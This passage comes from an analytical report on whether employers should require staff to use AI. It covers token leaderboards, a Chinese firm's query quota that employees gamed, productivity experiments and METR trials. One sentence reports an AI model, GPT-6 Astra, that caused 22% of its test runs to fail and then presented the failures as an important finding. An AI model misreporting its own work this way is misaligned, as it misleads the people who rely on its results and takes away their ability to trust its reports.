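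| Noise term (*R*) | Surplus from rewarding the count | Surplus from rewarding the result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 50 |
| 100 | 25 | 25 |
| 300 | 25 | 12.5 |

When the noise term is 300, the firm can give the worker only a quarter of the result, which produces only 2.5 units of useful use. Counting use does twice as well, even though half the worker's effort goes into padding. So counting use can be the better choice where results are very noisy. Many office jobs have results like this. A research team may do everything right and find nothing, and a lawyer can lose a well-prepared case.

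The example assumes, among other things that matter for AI, that noisier results call for weaker rewards. Prendergast (2002), in *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives*, points out that empirical research has had trouble finding this pattern. His explanation is that managers in uncertain settings also know less about what workers should be doing, so they leave the choice to the worker and pay for output. Many managers are in much the same position with AI. A manager who can't predict which tasks a chatbot will help with has noisy results, but also has little basis for prescribing the method.

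The example also assumes that padding is as tiring as useful work. If padding took a quarter of the effort, the best reward for a count would produce a surplus of only 10, less than rewarding results would produce even with a noise term of 300. Padding can take very little effort with AI agents, since an agent will work on a pointless task for hours while its user does something else.

Finally, the worker in the example does nothing useful without a reward. Suppose that half of the benefit of useful AI use goes to the worker, perhaps because it takes over dull parts of the job. The worker then does five useful units without a reward, and the surplus is 37.5. A reward of 2.5 per counted unit raises the surplus to 43.75. A reward of 5, the best choice in the original example, returns it to 37.5, and any higher reward leaves it lower than no reward would. The right amount of pressure therefore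 depends on how much useful work staff would do with AI unasked, which is the subject of the critics' third premise.

### The token leaderboards and their end

In 2026, staff at some technology companies padded their AI use by "tokenmaxxing", which means consuming AI tokens to score well on a usage measure. The best-known case was at Meta, where an employee built a leaderboard named "Claudeonomics", after Anthropic's model Claude. It tracked the company's more than 85,000 employees, listed the top 250 and gave out titles such as "Token Legend". It recorded more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days (Munis, 2026, *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete*). The top user averaged 281 billion, which would cost more than $1.4 million at $5 per million tokens.

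Nobody outside Meta knows the full bill for its AI use. Gergely, in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, estimated it at $900 million at Anthropic's list prices and thought it could still exceed $100 million after discounts. Meta engineers told him that people at the top of the leaderboard were producing throwaway work, and one blamed some outages on careless AI-generated code.

The leaderboard came down two days after the news site The Information reported on it. Gergely wrote that Meta had abolished it after a backlash on social media, but Meta told Munis that the employee had removed it without being asked. One long-serving engineer suspected that Meta had never worried much about waste, because records of staff using AI could help to train its next coding model. This is only a guess, and records of pointless work would presumably make poor training material. But it fits another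 of Kerr's explanations, that an organisation whose scheme seems to misfire may be getting what it wants, whatever it says in public.

Staff padded their AI use even where there was no apparent formal penalty. Microsoft had run a token leaderboard since January, and a fairly new engineer there told Gergely that the aim was to avoid looking like someone who "uses too little AI", rather than to climb the leaderboard. The engineer asked the AI questions that the company's documentation already answered, had it prototype features that nobody was going to build, and gave it tasks that would have been much faster to do by hand. At Salesforce, a desktop widget showed engineers a minimum expected spend, recently $100 on one coding tool and $70 on another. They could also look up what any colleague had spent, and many aimed for slightly above the average, which pushes the average up if enough people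 do it.

Amazon wanted more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week and had begun to track token consumption on internal leaderboards, according to The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*. The company told staff that these figures would not count in performance reviews. *'That doesn't sound very healthy'* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that several employees told the Financial Times they thought managers were watching anyway. Some employees set agents to work on trivial tasks to raise their scores.

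On 29 May 2026 Amazon shut down one of these rankings, KiroRank, which scored staff on their activity on the company's Kiro developer platform. People gave different reasons for the closure. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, told staff that it had been built with "good intentions" but had created extra costs, according to The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks*. He also told them, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI." Amazon officially announced that the leaderboard had achieved its goal of getting people to use the tools. Employees told 404 Media, a technology news site, that they suspected the real reasons were cheating and waste, and one admitted to cheating after managers had complained that they weren't using AI enough. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that KiroRank was only a test version that some employees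 used. These accounts may all be true, since a leaderboard can get people to start using a tool and later waste money.

Other companies retreated mainly because of cost. Uber had told employees to use AI as much as possible, 404 Media reported. Uber spent its entire 2026 AI budget in four months and in June capped each employee's spending at $1,500 a month, according to *Cognition CEO says tech companies got 'carried away' with token leaderboards* (Rogelberg, 2026). Documents that 404 Media obtained from half a dozen companies, including Atlassian, Adobe and Amazon, describe efforts to limit staff AI use. At one company, AI spending had tripled to more than $15 million a month.

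Accenture's apparent reversal attracted particular attention because of its promotion rule, which Julie Sweet was still defending on a podcast in March (Rogelberg, 2026, *If you want to get promoted*). Audio later leaked from an internal meeting about "soaring token spend". ITPro's *What we're seeing right now is just rapid escalation* reports that Accenture told some staff to stop using AI for basic tasks, and that its leaders were unhappy with non-engineers who used it for jobs such as turning PDFs into slides. Tom's Hardware took the same audio to be about spending at Accenture's clients, so it is uncertain how far Accenture reversed its own policy. If it did ask staff to use AI less for simple tasks while still collecting their log-ins, a senior manager could satisfy the promotion rule with the kind of use the company wanted to discourage.

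These cost problems are weaker evidence against usage targets than they seem. AI suppliers had begun to charge by the token instead of a flat fee, which made useful work more expensive as well as padding. Uber might have overspent even if all its AI use had been worthwhile. But token pricing does make padding worse for employers, because they pay for the extra tokens as well as losing staff time.

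The main defence of leaderboards is that they were meant to get people experimenting. Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, disliked what he heard about Amazon, but he told Roytburg that most people won't try something new without an incentive. Shopify best supports this defence. It had a token leaderboard in 2025, when the tools were weaker and most developers were still trying them out. Farhan Thawar, its head of engineering, wanted to celebrate heavy users and to find out why someone had spent, say, $1,000 in a month. Shopify later renamed the leaderboard a usage dashboard, so that people would stop competing on it, and added an automatic cut-off for sudden spikes in spending. The cut-off caught runaway agents and exposed some faults in the company's systems.

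Thawar is describing his own policy, so his account to Gergely is not independent evidence that it worked. But the account fits the theory, because Shopify used the number to decide whose work to look at, and someone who had padded their total would have had an awkward conversation with the head of engineering. Thawar also learned more from looking at whose tokens were the most expensive than at who had used the most, because the expensive ones tended to come from in-depth work.

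Other defences are less convincing. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, said that his best engineer spends the equivalent of his salary on tokens and is "5x to 10x more productive". That may well be a good use of Meta's money, but Bosworth already knew the engineer was productive, and a leaderboard has to work when the manager doesn't know who is. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, said he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer on $500,000 a year used less than $250,000 worth of tokens, but he has a commercial interest in token use because Nvidia sells the chips that process them.

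Scott Wu's company, Cognition, makes the coding agent Devin, so he too has an interest in heavy AI use, which makes his criticism more telling. He called tokenmaxxing "directionally correct" but said firms should rank engineers by what they produce. In the terms of the worked example, this is good advice if a firm can measure an engineer's output without too much noise, which software companies have struggled to do for decades. Gergely compares token counts to the old counts of lines of code, which engineers could raise just as easily by writing code that nobody needed.

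All these stories come from company statements and a few employees, most of them anonymous. They show that well-paid professionals will pad their AI use for very small rewards, sometimes just a better place on a list. It is unclear from these accounts how much of the 60 trillion tokens was padding, and a mandate might be worth having if the share was small.

### What staff did with a quota of 200 queries

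Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026) give the best estimate of that share in *When Less Is More*. They studied the Chinese medical-device company from the Hong Kong teaching case, where staff away from the production line had to make 200 queries a month. They obtained the full text and time of every query from March to December 2025 and linked the queries to personnel and sales records. Their main sample covers about 5,000 employees in 42 branches.

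The company had built an AI assistant on DeepSeek's language models and trained it further on internal documents, customer records and regulatory files. It seems to have been useful. A salesperson preparing for a hospital visit could put together a customer profile and sales pitch in about ten minutes, compared with 40 to 60 minutes by hand. But after the company opened it to staff on 1 March 2025, only 14.8% of them submitted a query by the end of the month.

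The chief executive's office then imposed the quota. Staff who repeatedly missed it paid a fine of 200 renminbi, about 2% of average monthly pay. The share of employees who had used the assistant at least once reached 46% by the end of April and 59.1% by the end of June, a fourfold increase in three months. Even so, four in ten had still never tried it, although the company had ordered all staff to use it.

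How people met the quota is less encouraging. Among employees who used the assistant in a given month, 12% made exactly 200 queries, and only 5% made more than 220. So many people would have no reason to stop at the same round number if they had been asking questions as their work required. Employees also used the assistant more heavily at the end of the month. Each working day in the first half accounted for about 3% of the month's queries, compared with 7% or 8% for each of the last few days.

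Gong and colleagues found that 31% of queries made under the 200-query quota were low-quality. They counted a query as low-quality if it repeated, word for word, one that the same employee had already made that month, or if it was personal or unrelated to work. A language model classified the queries by relevance, using each employee's job and branch as context. On a sample of 1,000 queries, its labels agreed closely with the majority view of three human readers.

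The true amount of padding could be somewhat lower or much higher. People sometimes repeat a question because they want a better answer, although the repeats clustered near the monthly deadline, which suggests another motive. The test for repeats would miss an employee who changed one word before resubmitting a question, or one who asked a sensible question and never read the reply. The researchers could see the queries but not whether anybody used the answers.

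### What happened when the company halved the quota

After three months, branches reported that staff found the quota time-consuming and hard to meet. In July, headquarters decided to cut it to 100 without having looked at the queries. It announced the change in a memo rather than a formal notice, so some branches took it as binding, while others treated it as guidance and waited for confirmation. This unplanned difference made the study possible. Nineteen branches switched in July and eight more by December, and fifteen were still enforcing the old quota at the end of the year.

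The researchers could therefore compare people under different quotas in the same month. They compared the change in each employee's behaviour when their branch switched with the change over the same period among employees whose branches had not switched. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes fixed differences between people and anything that affected the whole company, such as a better version of the assistant. It assumes that behaviour in the two groups would otherwise have changed in parallel, as it did before the switch. Neither a branch's size nor its earlier AI use predicted when it would switch, but branches whose managers acted promptly on a memo might still differ in ways that the company's records don't capture.

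The lower quota reduced AI use by 28.69 queries per person per month, or 30% of the average. Repeated and off-task queries fell by 25.97, about 90% of the reduction. Other work-related queries fell by 2.72, a change too small to distinguish from zero. Queries that scored ten out of ten for relevance to the employee's job rose by 11.5.

Gaming continued under the lower quota, with 11% of active users making exactly 100 queries, almost the same proportion as had made exactly 200 before. But the share of low-quality queries fell to 18%, and a quarter of active users made more than 110 queries, so the quota had less influence on how much people used the assistant. A few people also tried it for the first time around when the quota changed, perhaps because 100 queries looked achievable when 200 had not.

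The average result for work-related queries hides opposite changes in two groups. Employees who had previously come close to 200 in at least one month cut their work-related queries by about 20 a month and their low-quality queries by 39. Everyone else increased their work-related queries by about 14. The higher quota may have been getting some real work out of the first group, but those employees are also the most likely to have made up plausible work questions to reach the target. When the researchers allowed each branch to have its own trend over time, the overall fall in work-related queries grew to 8.68 and became marginally significant. Most of the lost use was still low-quality, but it is less certain that the company lost nothing useful than it appears from the headline figures.

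Even people who had tried the assistant voluntarily before the quota made far fewer low-quality queries once the requirement fell. The quota had led its most willing users to pad their usage too, which suggests that gaming is not limited to staff who dislike AI.

The researchers had individual sales figures for just over 500 salespeople, and found that cutting the quota raised their monthly sales by 7%. The gain appeared after the switch, persisted, and remained when they left out any one branch. If this estimate is right, the higher quota was costing the company far more in lost sales than it could have collected in fines.

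But 7% is surprisingly large. The salespeople made about 30 fewer queries a month. Even if each query had taken five minutes, making fewer of them would have saved only two and a half hours, or roughly 1.5% of a month's work. Gong and colleagues also measured how sales varied with each person's queries from month to month. By that measure, the observed drop in low-quality queries would go with a rise in sales of about 0.7%, a tenth of the effect they estimated. The larger effect may have arisen because the rush to meet the quota came at the end of the month and took time that salespeople needed to close deals. Or the true effect may be smaller than 7%. The salespeople worked in only eight branches, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to about 15%. The evidence that sales rose is reasonably good, but the exact figure is too uncertain to plan around.

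The study also corrects an earlier account of the same company. *The Double-Edged Sword of Mandatory AI Adoption* (Gong, Li and Pu, 2026), the January teaching case, reported that a high total number of queries went with lower sales. In the September paper, that relationship is not statistically significant. Sales were instead related to the kind of query, with repeated and off-task queries going with lower sales and work-related ones with higher sales. These are correlations, and a salesperson having a good month may make more work-related queries because they have more customers to ask about.

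An employer could now count only the good queries, since the researchers' method shows that a language model can label every query cheaply. But the researchers applied their labels afterwards, to people who didn't know about them. If the labels decided who paid a fine, staff would have a reason to ask questions that merely looked relevant, and they could get an AI assistant to write them. The employer would also have to read everything its staff typed.

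### How far the study counts against mandates

The strongest evidence in the study is about the cut from 200 queries to 100. The evidence that the mandate got people to use AI is weaker, because the quota began in every branch on the same day and there was no control group. Some of the people who started in April or May would surely have done so anyway, as the tool was only a month old and colleagues were starting to talk about it. This is unlikely to explain the whole increase, since 31.2% of all employees first tried the assistant in the month after the order. But first use is weak evidence of lasting adoption, and the researchers treat it as experimentation rather than a sign that people had made the tool part of their work.

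The voluntary period also lasted only a month, so the 14.8% tells an employer little about what paid learning time might have achieved.

The sales result covers only one occupation, whose output is unusually easy to measure. Engineers and administrators at the company may have gained or lost from the lower quota, but no monthly figure records this. A usage target also makes least sense for salespeople, because the company can already see what they sell. In the worked example, counting use had an advantage only where results were very noisy, and the study has no performance data for jobs of that kind.

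Above all, the company lowered its quota but never abolished it. Every branch required either 200 queries or 100, so the researchers could not observe what staff would have done without a quota. Gong and colleagues think a target can be too low as well as too high, because people may need a push to get past the early effort of learning. Their results are strong evidence against a quota of 200 at this company, but are compatible with an ideal quota of 100, 20 or none.

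## Whether AI helps enough jobs to be required of everyone

Salespeople at the Chinese medical-device company had a useful AI assistant, yet they apparently sold more after the company asked them to use it less. This can happen because a tool may be excellent for part of a job and a nuisance for the rest. The second premise of the case against mandates is that AI's value varies by task and by person, and that staff often see where it helps better than their managers do. The variation is easy to document, but it is much less certain that staff can see it, and some of the best evidence on this point goes against the critics of mandates.

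### Why an average gain is not enough

Suppose AI saves an analyst 20 minutes on 60% of tasks and wastes 10 minutes on the other 40%. An analyst who used it for everything would gain 12 minutes per task on average and lose 4, for a net saving of 8. A manager who measured that saving would be right to buy the tool. But an analyst who used AI only where it helped would save an average of 12 minutes per task, so a rule to use it for everything would lose a third of the possible gain.

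But analysts may not know which tasks AI will speed up. If they sort a proportion *q* of tasks correctly, they save 12*q* − 4(1 − *q*) minutes per task, which is more than 8 only when *q* is above 75%. They also need to be more accurate as AI improves, even if the time saved or wasted on each task stays the same.

| Share of tasks where AI helps | Minutes saved per task by using AI for everything | Minutes saved per task by perfect choice | Accuracy at which free choice does better than using AI for everything |
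|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 8 | 12 | above 75% |
| 80% | 14 | 16 | above 89% |
| 95% | 18.5 | 19 | above 97% |

In the last row, staff have to be right almost every time to do better than a blanket rule, and even perfect judgement would save them only half a minute per task.

A mandate can correct underuse of AI, but it can't correct overuse and may make it worse. Analysts who overrate AI will use it for everything anyway, so a mandate does nothing for them. Analysts who underrate it, and use it on only a third of the tasks where it helps, save 4 minutes per task in the first row, and a rule to use it for everything would double that.

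Few employers require AI for every task. KPMG's target lets staff choose which tasks to use it for, so people with plenty of suitable work can meet it easily. Such a target is harder to meet for people whose jobs include few suitable tasks, like the specialists who objected at Meta. Differences between jobs therefore matter more for this kind of quota than differences between tasks within a job.

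### What the workplace experiments measured

*AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the research and found productivity gains of 20% to 60% in controlled trials and 15% to 30% in field experiments. But more than 70% of the experiments used simple tasks, with clear goals and little need for specialist knowledge, background information or coordination with other people. A company-wide mandate also covers many jobs whose tasks are very different.

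The case for requiring AI is stronger in customer support than in most jobs. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 support agents whose company was gradually introducing an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-3 family of models. It suggested replies during chats with customers, which the agents could use, edit or ignore. According to the summary in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026), agents resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Novices and less skilled agents gained 30% or more, while the most experienced gained very little. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond also found a small decline in the quality of the best agents' work.

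The company knew how many issues each agent resolved with and without the assistant, whereas an individual agent could only guess. Based on these figures, the company might reasonably have required new recruits to use the assistant, but it had little reason to require its best agents to use it.

Cui and colleagues pooled three field experiments with 4,867 software developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. Each company gave randomly chosen developers access to an early version of GitHub Copilot, which mostly completed the code they were typing. Access increased the number of completed tasks by 26% on average, and less experienced developers gained more. A count of completed tasks doesn't show how valuable each one was, but it is a better measure than tokens or log-ins.

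Junior staff don't always gain the most from AI, so firms shouldn't assume that juniors are the right people to give it to. Cruces and colleagues also cite research by Daniotti and others on more than 160,000 developers, which found that the gains went mainly to experienced developers. Otis and others gave Kenyan entrepreneurs an AI business adviser in an experiment and found no significant average effect on revenue or profit. That average hid gains among entrepreneurs who had been doing well and losses among those who had been doing badly.

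In Cruces and colleagues' own trial, by contrast, AI narrowed the gap between more and less educated people. They gave 1,174 Argentine adults a business problem to solve, with or without an assistant based on GPT-4.1. The better-educated group scored 0.55 standard deviations higher than the less-educated group without the assistant, but only 0.14 higher with it. Everyone had the same problem, which needed no knowledge of a particular firm, whereas the entrepreneurs had to decide which advice suited their own business. Weaker performers may have gone wrong in making that decision.

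How much AI helps can also change partway through a project. O'Reilly, a technical publisher, describes a Harvard Business School study of 78 workers who used AI on tasks outside their expertise. AI helped all of them equally with brainstorming, but when they carried out the work, those whose skills were furthest from the subject did 13% worse than the experts. A manager who judged AI by the brainstorming alone would have overestimated how much it could help a newcomer do the work.

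In an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, Dell'Acqua and colleagues found the sharpest contrast between tasks. On work that suited GPT-4, such as developing and marketing a new product, consultants with AI completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced better answers. Consultants who had scored in the lower half beforehand improved by 43%, and those in the upper half by 17%.

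The researchers designed another task to mislead the model. Consultants had to advise a company using a spreadsheet and interview notes, and the figures pointed to the wrong answer unless the consultants read the notes carefully. About 84% of those without AI got it right, compared with 70% of those with AI and 60% of those who had AI and a short training session in using it. The model's failure only partly explains these results, because the consultants were able people who had everything they needed to notice the mistake.

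This result counts against mandates, since a rule to use AI would have pushed more consultants towards the wrong answer. But it doesn't support the critics' claim that staff are the best judges of when to use AI, because the consultants failed to recognise a task where they should have distrusted the tool. The training result is also a problem for the proposal to replace mandates with funded tools, because training in how to write prompts may make people more confident without making them better at spotting errors.

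The largest of these experiments, which also covered the widest range of jobs, was *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025). It followed 7,137 office workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. A random half received Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that ran on OpenAI's models of the time and was built into email, documents and video meetings. Nobody had to use it. Getting a licence led some people to use Copilot regularly, meaning in at least half of the weeks. These people spent 3.6 fewer hours a week on email, or 31% less. They seem to have finished documents somewhat faster, but they spent the same amount of time in meetings.

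The researchers could see how people spent their time but not what they produced, so the study can't show whether the saved hours benefited the firms. The contrast between email and meetings is still useful because people can change how they handle their own email, but a shorter meeting requires everyone else to leave early too. Letting each person choose might therefore miss gains that depend on a whole team changing its habits. A quota for individuals would also miss those gains, so they are a better argument for letting teams decide together how to use AI than for a quota.

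Use also varied widely between employers. Workers used Copilot in 6% of weeks on average at the firm with the lowest use, and in 75% at the firm with the highest. The firm people worked for explained 26% of the differences in how often they used it, while their earlier patterns of email, meetings and document work explained 12%. The second figure would probably be higher if people had simply used AI wherever it suited their work, although counts of emails and meetings are a crude description of a job. Dillon and colleagues suspect that training and management made part of the difference, which would mean that employers influence how much staff use AI even when they leave the choice to them.

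All of these models are now obsolete, and today's tools would probably produce larger gains on many of the same tasks. The experiments with support agents, developers and office workers also tested the effect of offering AI to people who could ignore it, while a mandate mainly affects people who do ignore it. Those people might gain less than willing users if AI doesn't suit their work, or more if they have misjudged it. An employer can't tell which is true from the average gain among willing users.

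### How well workers judge AI's effect on their own work

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, tested workers' judgement directly in an early 2025 trial. It recruited 16 experienced developers who maintained large open-source projects and asked them to list 246 real tasks from those projects. METR then decided at random, for each task, whether the developer could use AI. The developers mostly worked in the code editor Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 models, which were among the best then available.

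Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their task time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI. The 95% confidence interval, from 2% to 39% longer, only just excludes no effect, and the trial covered a small group working on code they knew extremely well. The gap between their estimates and the measured result is harder to dismiss, because it was about 40 percentage points and remained after they had done the work.

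These were expert workers doing their own tasks, so the critics' premise should have been most likely to hold here. Outside experts did no better. The economists and AI researchers METR consulted had predicted that AI would save nearly 40% of the developers' time. A manager with the same optimism would have issued a mandate and slowed the developers down further. The trial is therefore evidence against trusting anyone's impressions of AI, including managers'.

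METR started a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025. But in February, METR (2026) reported that many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, even for $50 an hour on tasks they chose themselves. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it.

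Among ten developers from the original trial, tasks took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). Among 47 new recruits, they took 4% less time (15% less to 9% more). METR considers these estimated savings unreliable and probably too low, since the missing tasks were the ones where developers expected AI to help most. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour, which may have put some people off, and developers who ran several agents at once struggled to say how long each task had taken. METR thinks AI was probably saving developers more time by early 2026 than a year earlier.

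A mandate would have been pointless for these developers, because they were turning down pay rather than work without AI. But their enthusiasm alone doesn't show that they were right, since the developers in the first trial had been enthusiastic too.

A survey published in May gives further reasons for caution. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and academics, how AI had affected the speed and value of their work. The median answers were that they worked three times as fast but produced only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how the question was worded. The two can differ because AI makes some low-priority jobs so quick that people start doing them. For example, a researcher might spend an afternoon building an interactive dashboard that would once have taken a week, even though the project doesn't need one. An employer that measures time saved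 will count that week as a gain.

Some of these people probably overestimated even the value. Seven reported at least a tenfold increase, and METR, which could inspect public work by two of them, was confident that both had exaggerated. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial. If so, people may judge AI's effects more accurately once they have seen good measurements, which an employer could supply. The sample was far from representative, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

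METR also recommends that future surveys ask managers or productivity researchers rather than workers, because they may give more grounded answers. This poses a problem for the second premise, although METR had in mind people who see many employees' results. An executive who has only read about AI would hardly qualify.

Developers' estimates of how much time AI saves them can also fall. In Atlassian's annual survey, the share who said it saved them at least ten hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year, according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026). The models improved a great deal over that year. Developers may have taken on more checking, or stopped comparing themselves with how they worked before AI. Neither year's figure seems reliable enough to base a policy on.

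The evidence that people underrate AI is less direct. Some developers in Miller and colleagues' interviews gave up on Copilot quickly, and many staff at the Chinese company ignored its assistant until the quota took effect. Some of those staff may have been busy, but they can't have been judging the tool from experience. The second premise therefore needs a qualification. Workers know their tasks best, but they can badly overrate or underrate how much AI helps with them.

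### Agents, and how quickly rules go out of date

By late 2026, employers were deciding whether to require staff to use AI tools that carry out whole assignments. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, tested such tools on its own work. It gave six models 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres and the planning of experiments. Each model had its own workspace, a Google account and roughly the information a new employee would have. It got one attempt, without human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

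*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the best two models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee's work. Models did better at well-defined coding and data analysis than at work requiring judgement. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing, which someone who didn't know the subject might have believed.

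Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models a few weeks later. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65% on average and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points more, although the two have similar scores on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models reached contractor level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt.

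These tests measure whether AI can do a job alone, while most mandates require people to work with it. A report that meets 82% of the criteria may save its user a day of work, or add a day if the faults are hard to find. But the results weaken the case for a rule that simply requires staff to use AI, because AI's value evidently depends on the task and the model, and employers can't reliably choose which model to buy from general benchmark scores.

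The results also go out of date quickly. Epoch dropped a simple chart-making task from its October test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and the organisation now partly automates that step. In the Remote Labor Index, described in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human evaluators judge whether agents' work on real freelance projects is at least as good as a paid professional's. The Decoder reported that the best agent passed on 2.5% of the 240 projects when the index began and on 16.1% eight months later. The projects include architecture, animation and audio as well as data analysis, so the figure does not predict results in any particular office. The best agent scores 75.5% on multi-hour tasks in investment banking, corporate law and consulting in Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, though Mercor designed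 the test and has a business interest in this market.

People who work with AI benefit from newer models too. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains AI models. Each participant was randomly assigned one of two Claude models. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The pilot had no group without AI, so it can't show how much either model helped.

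The largest gains may come at the AI companies themselves. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the benchmarks, and discloses that Anthropic withheld from publication most of the evidence METR found most informative. Even if the central estimate is right, few employers resemble Anthropic, whose staff build the tools, know their weaknesses and can test much of their work automatically.

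As AI becomes more capable, the case for adopting it gets stronger. So does the case for mandates if staff are slow to revise their opinions, because each new model makes their old reasons for avoiding AI less likely to still apply. But any rule about where AI helps also goes out of date sooner. An employer that listed compulsory and forbidden uses would probably be forbidding something useful within months, and might be requiring people to supervise a step that AI could by then do alone.

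A rule that names no tasks avoids this problem but can be expensive. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes AI's effect as "nowhere near evenly distributed across the economy". Many tasks don't justify the price of Fable 5.2, and a general duty to use AI gives staff no reason to ask whether a cheaper model, or no model, would do. The better response to rapid change is to give staff paid time every few months to retest AI on their own tasks, with some measurement of the results.

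### Costs that fall on colleagues

Workers who correctly judge how AI affects their own time may still use it in ways that are bad for the firm. An employee can save a morning by having a chatbot write a ten-page report in five minutes, but a colleague may then spend a morning working out that the report contains little of use. Kate Niederhoffer and colleagues at BetterUp, a coaching company, and Stanford University's Social Media Lab use the term "workslop" for AI-generated work that looks finished but lacks the substance to move a task forward.

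Researchers surveyed 1,150 full-time employees in the United States for a Harvard Business Review article in September 2025, and 40% said they had received workslop, AI-generated work that looks good but lacks substance, in the previous month. Respondents spent an average of almost two hours dealing with each case, which the researchers valued at $186 a month for each person affected. For a company of 10,000 people, that comes to more than $9 million a year. About half of the recipients also thought less of the sender's ability and reliability, so senders may eventually be worse off, though they probably won't learn why.

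These numbers are uncertain. Respondents decided for themselves what counted as workslop, and people who dislike AI may blame it for reports that would have been just as empty without it. The two-hour figure is an estimate from memory, and METR's developers got similar estimates badly wrong. The survey also had no baseline, though colleagues were sending each other padded documents long before 2025.

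AI output can also add to other people's work, as well as annoy them. InfoQ reports that engineering leaders told Atlassian they spend more time than developers do on managing and correcting AI output. O'Reilly cites data from the company CircleCI, covering 28 million runs of its automated software checks. The number of runs rose by 59%, but the median team's runs on the main branch, the shared version of the code, fell by 7%. Some of the extra activity may be harmless experimentation by agents. But if more code is waiting for people to review it, a developer who feels much faster may only be giving reviewers a longer backlog.

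Niederhoffer and colleagues partly blame leaders who urge staff to use AI everywhere, and a usage target would plausibly encourage workslop. But their survey didn't compare employers with and without mandates, and people under no pressure also have a reason to send a colleague an unchecked draft. The critics' argument for leaving the choice to staff is therefore weakest where one person uses AI and another has to fix the result. An employer can deal with that without requiring or banning AI. It can make whoever sends a piece of work responsible for its accuracy and let colleagues send it back.

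## Whether staff take up AI when tools, training and time are paid for

Making people answer for the quality of what they send can restrain careless AI users, but it doesn't affect colleagues who have never opened the tool, and employers often issue mandates because of those colleagues. The third premise of the case against mandates is that these people don't need to be forced, because most staff adopt AI where it is useful once the employer has paid for tools and learning time. Free access alone can fail badly. At the Chinese medical-device company, only about one employee in seven tried the assistant in its first month. But critics of mandates propose more than access, so how much this example counts against them depends largely on why the others didn't try it.

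### What an employer's money can remove

An employer that spends enough can reduce four common obstacles to using AI. The simplest is price, since the firm can buy the licence. Some staff lack permission, because the firm bans chatbots or has never said whether staff may share client data with them. The firm can fix this by supplying a secure version and telling staff to go ahead. It can also train staff who lack the skills and give paid hours to those who lack the time.

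Paying for tools, training and time helps much less with people who distrust the tool or the employer's reasons for supplying it, who fear for their jobs, or who have no task that AI does well. According to HCAMag's *Why employees fake AI adoption, and how you can win them over*, Das Narayandas and Shunyuan Zhang of Harvard Business School argue that the main obstacle is a threat to how capable people feel at work, rather than a skills gap or weak training. If they are right, a course might worsen that threat for a respected expert who has to be a beginner in front of colleagues.

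The division is less clear in practice, because someone who sees no use for AI may just not have found one. Gonzalez (2026), in *Five strategies for deeper AI adoption at work*, describes a Stanford study of Google staff. Many of them found that learning a tool and getting a good result took more effort than the result was worth. They were often just replacing an existing task with an AI version of it. People who got more from AI started with whatever was holding up their work, then looked for a tool that could help. That search takes time, which an employer can pay for. Gonzalez works at Google DeepMind, though, and a company that sells AI has an interest in blaming disappointing results on the way people use it.

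Habit is harder to classify. The Behavioural Insights Team's *AI & Human Behaviour* (2025) describes an experiment in which people had to find answers on British government web pages. Only 40% of those who could see a chatbot sent it a message, although it was free, easy to use and there for that purpose. Some of the others probably found the answer just as quickly by reading. But 53% used the chatbot when it had a whole page to itself, compared with 31% and 26% in the two versions where it sat in a small box in the corner, so people can't have been deciding only on how useful it was.

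Partly for this reason, BIT advises leaders to go beyond funding and signal that they expect AI use for certain tasks. It also warns that people may resist a tool if they feel it has been imposed on them. An employer could follow both pieces of advice, but only if the expectation stops well short of a threat.

### The Danish surveys

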